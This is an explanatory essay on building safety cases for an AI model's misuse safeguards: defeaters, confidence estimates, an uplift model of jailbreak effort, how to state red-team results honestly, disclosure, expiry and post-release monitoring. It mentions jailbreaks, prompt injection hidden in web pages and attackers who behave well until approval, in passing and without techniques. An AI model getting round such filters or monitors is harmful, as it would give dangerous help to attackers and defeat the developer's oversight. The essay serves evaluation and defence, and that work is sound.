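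A defeater is a specific reason why a step in a safety case might be wrong. In this example, the company might not follow its emergency procedure in a real crisis, even though the drill went well. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts defeaters by what they attack, and the company with the assistant could face all three sorts:

- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false. An outsider might publish a prompt that gets past the filter.
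- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. The judge might overlook dangerous advice in the form of a story.
- An undercutting defeater breaks the link between the two. All 10,000 attempts may really have failed, but the testers may not have tried what attackers will try.

Another 10,000 attempts of the same kind would answer none of these objections.

Developers are badly placed to find defeaters in their own safety cases, since they usually hope to release the system. Barrett and colleagues recommend giving the job to people whose goal is to find flaws, first inside the organisation and then outside it. They cite an outside review that uncovered a risk of accidental launch in a missile defence system. One participant thought it helped that the reviewers weren't trying to confirm the system was safe.

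Checklists can help too. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) sorts published defeaters into seven categories, such as logical fallacies, invalid evidence and changes in operating conditions. It draws on only six safety arguments, so its list is a starting point at best.

### Should confidence be a number?

Bloomfield and Rushby's framework for safety cases, Assurance 2.0, makes the search for defeaters, or doubts about the case, central. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) ties confidence to the number and severity of the defeaters that people have considered and then eliminated or mitigated. While a defeater remains open, the claim it affects and every claim that depends on it count as unsupported. If nobody can eliminate a defeater, someone has to assess the risk and explicitly accept it.

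An older proposal counts defeaters. A developer who has resolved 10 out of 12 reports a "Baconian probability" of 10|12. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) points out that nobody has defined how much each resolved defeater should raise confidence. The developer could also inflate the count to 98|100 by adding and resolving 88 trivial defeaters, with the same two serious ones still open. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of such "confidence-inflating" defeaters and recommends recording the reason for including or dismissing each one.

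Barrett and colleagues hoped to calculate a probability that a developer could use to see which doubts matter most and decide when to stop working on the safety case. They tried two methods on the seven-day claim. One multiplies the confidence in each component, assuming the components are independent. The other adds up the doubts to get a lower limit on overall confidence, which holds even if the components are not independent. With illustrative inputs, the first method gave 20 percent and the second gave a lower limit of zero.

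The two methods agree better when confidence is high, but it has to be very high. The argument for the seven-day claim has seven components, counting the assumptions that link the claims and evidence. To be 95 percent confident in the claim, an assessor would need about 99.3 percent confidence in every component with either method, and this argument is only a small part of a safety case. A more thorough argument yields lower confidence, because each additional assumption it spells out adds another doubt.

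*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) reports Bloomfield and Rushby's view that confidence can't be reduced to a single measurement. They look separately at the strength of the argument, the defeaters, and the remaining doubts. They suggest that a developer who wants to justify a particular probability of failure should put that number in the claim itself and argue for it there.

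Their advice suits the company, which can state an upper limit on a failure rate, with a confidence level for the sampling error, without claiming to know how confident anyone should be overall. These two kinds of confidence are easy to confuse. If an assessor is only 70 percent confident that the testers resemble the attackers, then confidence in an argument that depends on that resemblance can't exceed 70 percent, no matter how many attempts the testers make. The company can use even a rough 70 percent internally to see that better testers would help more than additional attempts.

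### A safety case for misuse safeguards

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at AISI, make such an argument for a hypothetical AI assistant. They follow the five steps of AISI's *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards*. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve and against whom, describes the safeguards, evaluates them in two steps, and assembles the results into an argument.

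The attackers in this example are novices with less than $30,000 who want to cause large-scale harm. The developer claims that the assistant keeps the expected harm below a threshold. Experts list the dangerous requests that such a project would involve. Testers who are more skilled than the novices then try to get the assistant to answer them, and the developer records how long this takes. To save time, the developer doesn't ban the testers' accounts. Whenever a tester would have lost an account, the developer adds the time needed to get a new one, which a separate team has measured, to the tester's total.

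An "uplift model" converts those hours into risk. Suppose a novice needs answers to r requests and makes Q of them a day, and that getting past the safeguards takes E(r) days altogether. Clymer and colleagues assume that

chance of success after r/Q + E(r) days with safeguards = chance after r/Q days without them

The safeguards make each stage of the project take longer, and some people give up. In an invented example, a novice needs 40 answers and can get two a day without safeguards, so the project takes 20 days. The safeguards add 30 days. Ten people start such a project each year. Half would persist for 20 days but only a tenth for 50, and anyone who finishes has a 5 percent chance of causing the harm. The safeguards then reduce the expected number of successes from 0.25 to 0.05 a year. The developer multiplies the 0.05 by the damage per success and subtracts the risk that would exist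 without the assistant.

Unlike an attack success rate, this procedure shows why an hour of an attacker's time matters. But only the 30 days come from testing the safeguards, and the result is sensitive to the other inputs. If 40 percent of the novices, instead of 10 percent, would persist for 50 days, the safeguards reduce the expected successes only from 0.25 to 0.20. Much of the evidence in the safety case is expert judgement about such numbers. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, though they think it is generally better than no model.

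Clymer and colleagues' safety case also covers the period after release, when someone might find a universal jailbreak. The developer keeps testers working, pays for reported jailbreaks and buys others on black markets. If the forecast risk approaches the threshold, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. In a simulation where the safeguards suddenly failed completely, the risk took three months to cross the threshold because the novices' projects were slow, so one month was fast enough. A month would be far too slow if a few answers over a few days were enough to cause the harm, a problem the safety case does not solve.

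*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that safety cases for AI alignment take their name from older industries but differ a lot from established practice there. In particular, they are rarely treated as a tool for managing hazards throughout a system's life. The objection applies less to Clymer and colleagues, whose argument depends on what the developer does after release, but their developer is hypothetical.

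Developers have published some of the evidence needed for a safety case. In 2026, for example, OpenAI published the results of its tests of GPT-6 Astra with adaptive attackers. To complete the case, a developer has to connect such results to a specific harm and answer the objections to each step of the argument.

### Two statements about the same tests

The company could make its draft sound more scientific by writing, "After 10,000 attacks without a failure, we are 95 percent confident that the assistant is 99.97 percent safe."

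This reasoning contains several of the fallacies on Gohar and colleagues' list. One is an argument from ignorance, like concluding that a battery is healthy because it has never had a fault. Another is a hasty generalisation from the testers' attempts to everyone's. A third is false precision, because the 0.03 percent limit depends on treating 50 rewordings of one idea as 50 independent attempts.

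To write a better statement, the company needs two more results. Suppose it has shown its judge 50 known failures, and the judge recognised them all. It has also asked 20 people without specialist training to attack the assistant for 40 hours each, reading its replies and adapting to them, and none of them succeeded. It could then write:

> Version 3.2 of the assistant, with filter 14 at its standard threshold and no tools, gave no help of the prohibited kind in 10,000 attack attempts (200 ideas in 50 wordings each). We are 95 percent confident that at most 2 percent of further ideas from the same testers would work in at least one of 50 wordings. Twenty people without specialist training also failed after 40 hours each, but up to 14 percent of such people might succeed. We have not tested specialists, or conversations of more than 20 messages. The filter refused 30 of 2,000 legitimate requests,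 including 20 of the 40 most similar to prohibited ones. This statement applies until we change the assistant, someone finds a way past the filter, or 90 days have passed.

The opening clause names the exact combination the testers attacked. "Help of the prohibited kind" should refer to a published definition, the same one the judge applied.

The company counts ideas because it can't show that the rewordings are independent. If an idea counts as successful when any of its 50 wordings works, the relation between the wordings no longer matters.

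The rule of three would give a limit of 1.5 percent for 200 ideas, but the company uses 2 percent because the judge might have missed a failure. At 97.5 percent confidence, the judge would report a failure for at most 1.83 percent of ideas. With the same confidence, a judge that recognised all 50 failures it was given catches at least 92.9 percent of failures like those. Dividing 1.83 by 0.929 gives about 2 percent. Each limit has a 2.5 percent chance of being wrong, so we can be at least 95 percent confident that both hold. The calculation doesn't cover kinds of failure that were missing from the 50.

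"From the same testers" prevents readers from applying the 2 percent to anyone else.

The clause about the 20 people contains the least impressive number in the statement, but probably the most relevant one. An adaptive attacker's attempts depend on one another, so each person counts as one independent trial, and 20 people without a success rule out only success rates above 14 percent. To lower that limit to 5 percent, the company would need 59 people to try and fail. If it leaves the clause out, readers might take the 2 percent as a limit on how many attackers succeed.

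Because the company states what it has not tested, a customer who worries about specialists can see that these results don't help. The refusal figures show that the filter didn't pass by blocking everything, but that it will often refuse borderline requests.

The statement doesn't use the word "safe". Whether a 14 percent limit is acceptable depends on how much harm a successful attack could do, what other safeguards exist and how useful the assistant is. Someone has to make that decision and take responsibility for it, and the statement provides the test results they need.

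### What the full report should disclose

A statement of this length fits into release notes. To check it, a reader needs a fuller report.

| Item | What the developer should disclose |
|---|---|
| Version | Model, filter, threshold, instructions and tools, with the dates of the tests |
| Attacker | Skill, access, knowledge of the defence, and aim |
| Effort | Attempts, hours and money spent on each goal, including by teams that failed |
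| Sampling | How testers chose attacks and legitimate requests, what counts as one independent result, and when they had planned to stop |
| Judge | The definition of failure, and the judge's error rates for each system and attack method |
| Failures | Every failure found, the repair, and the tests that the developer ran again afterwards |
| False refusals | Separate rates for ordinary and borderline requests |
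| Untested regions | Users, languages, tools and methods of attack that the tests left out |
| Expiry | The changes, discoveries and dates that void the claim |

Developers are most likely to leave out the failures they have repaired. "No failures in 10,000 attempts" may be true of the final version even if testers broke the previous six. A reader who knows about those six will wonder whether the seventh survived because it is better or because the testers had run out of ideas.

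Chouldechova and colleagues found that many studies don't explain how they calculated their success rates, and that other researchers usually can't correct the results without very detailed records. Developers should therefore save the outcome of every attempt, so that someone else can recalculate a rate per attempt as a rate per goal. Developers have good reason not to publish attacks that still work, but they can publish the counts and show the attacks to an outside assessor in confidence.

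### Why the claim expires

A claim based on tests can stop being true even if every test was sound. Barrett and colleagues suggest adding "contextual doubt" to the doubts that Assurance 2.0 covers, to account for changes outside the system that the developer doesn't control. *Defeater Cards* recommends writing down the assumptions behind each judgement, so that reviewers know what to reopen when something changes.

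For the company, the most obvious change is an update to the model or filter, but a new tool can have the same effect even if both stay the same. In the tests, all the text reaching the assistant came from the user. If the company adds web search, an attacker can hide instructions in a web page, and none of the 10,000 attempts tested that kind of attack.

New users can also make the results out of date. If the company sells the assistant to a network of hospitals, borderline requests may become much more common, and the estimate of 1.5 percent for the overall refusal rate would then be too low. The limit for attackers without specialist training applies only to people like the 20 who took part, using the tools available that month. A better attack program would make such people more effective attackers.

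The statement also has an expiry date because the company knows about its own updates in advance but may not notice a new attack program. The ninety-day limit is a judgement rather than a calculation, and a company in a fast-moving field might choose a shorter one.

Some attackers may deliberately leave a system's behaviour unchanged until the developer has approved it, and act only afterwards. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, proves that a finished test can't limit the harm from such an attacker. To limit that harm, the developer has to keep watching the system or cut off the attacker's access.

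### Watching the system after release

Aircraft makers can build confidence in a new model in stages, rather than justifying a billion safe hours by the day it enters service. Bloomfield and Rushby describe this method, called bootstrapping. Only a few aircraft fly in the first year, so the maker may need confidence for only 100,000 hours. If engineers are already 95 percent confident that the design has no faults, 10,000 hours of testing without a failure can be enough, because under that assumption n failure-free hours make another 10n likely. The first year's flights then provide evidence for the second year, when more aircraft are in service.

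The safety researcher Philip Koopman has objected that this exposes early passengers to a greater estimated risk. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that it does, but reply that the risk is acceptable from the start and that experience only lowers the estimate.

An AI developer can also release a system gradually, and should learn from doing so. But the tenfold gain depends on strong prior confidence that the system has no faults, and nobody can justify that confidence for a language model. Bootstrapping also assumes that the future will resemble the past, but a first year without incidents among a few thousand users may mean only that the assistant was not yet worth attacking.

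Incident reports provide evidence of what real attackers do, which tests can't. In commercial aviation, investigators look into every accident and incident, and regulators can order repairs or ground a fleet, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Peter Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet significantly safer in the long run, even if the aircraft keep flying and some repairs are imperfect. The benefit is less certain for an AI filter, because retraining it can introduce new failures.

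A lack of incident reports is weak evidence of safety, because someone who gets dangerous help from an assistant has no reason to report it. The company therefore has to look for failures itself, for example by checking a random sample of conversations. If it checks 1,000 a week and one conversation in 10,000 contains a failure, it has a 9.5 percent chance of finding one each week and will need about ten weeks on average. If the rate is one in a million, it will need about 19 years on average. Random samples are good for tracking false refusals and changes in how people use the assistant. To find rare attacks, the company does better to examine suspicious accounts, pay for reported jailbreaks and have its own testers keep looking.

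The company should also decide before release what would make it withdraw the assistant or restrict access. For severe harms, one confirmed failure may be enough. For less serious ones, the company can use a running score like the one for deciding when to stop a test, except that failures raise it instead of lowering it. Suppose the company tolerates one failure in 1,000 of the conversations it checks. Starting from 1, it multiplies the score by ten after each failure and by 0.991 after each clean conversation, and stops the service if the score reaches 100. If the true failure rate is within the limit, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 percent.

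This score is designed to detect a failure rate of one in 100 and is poor at detecting smaller increases. If the true rate is two in 1,000, twice what the company tolerates, there is at most a 10 percent chance that the score will ever stop the service. Over a million conversations, the company would usually see about 2,000 failures instead of the 1,000 it tolerates. Singh shows that averaging many scores, each designed for a different failure rate, avoids this weakness even if the attacker knows the rule. With the company's numbers, the average would typically stop the service after roughly 30,000 conversations and 60 failures.

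Such a rule works only if the company can recognise the failures and actually stops when the score requires it. It also can't undo harm from failures that occur before the alarm. Singh notes that the EU's AI Act already requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale, and that NIST guidance covers incident response and taking systems out of service.

The company also needs to know how quickly it can act. Clymer and colleagues suggest rehearsing the response before release, since a promise to repair a filter or restrict access within a month is hard to rely on if nobody has tried doing so.
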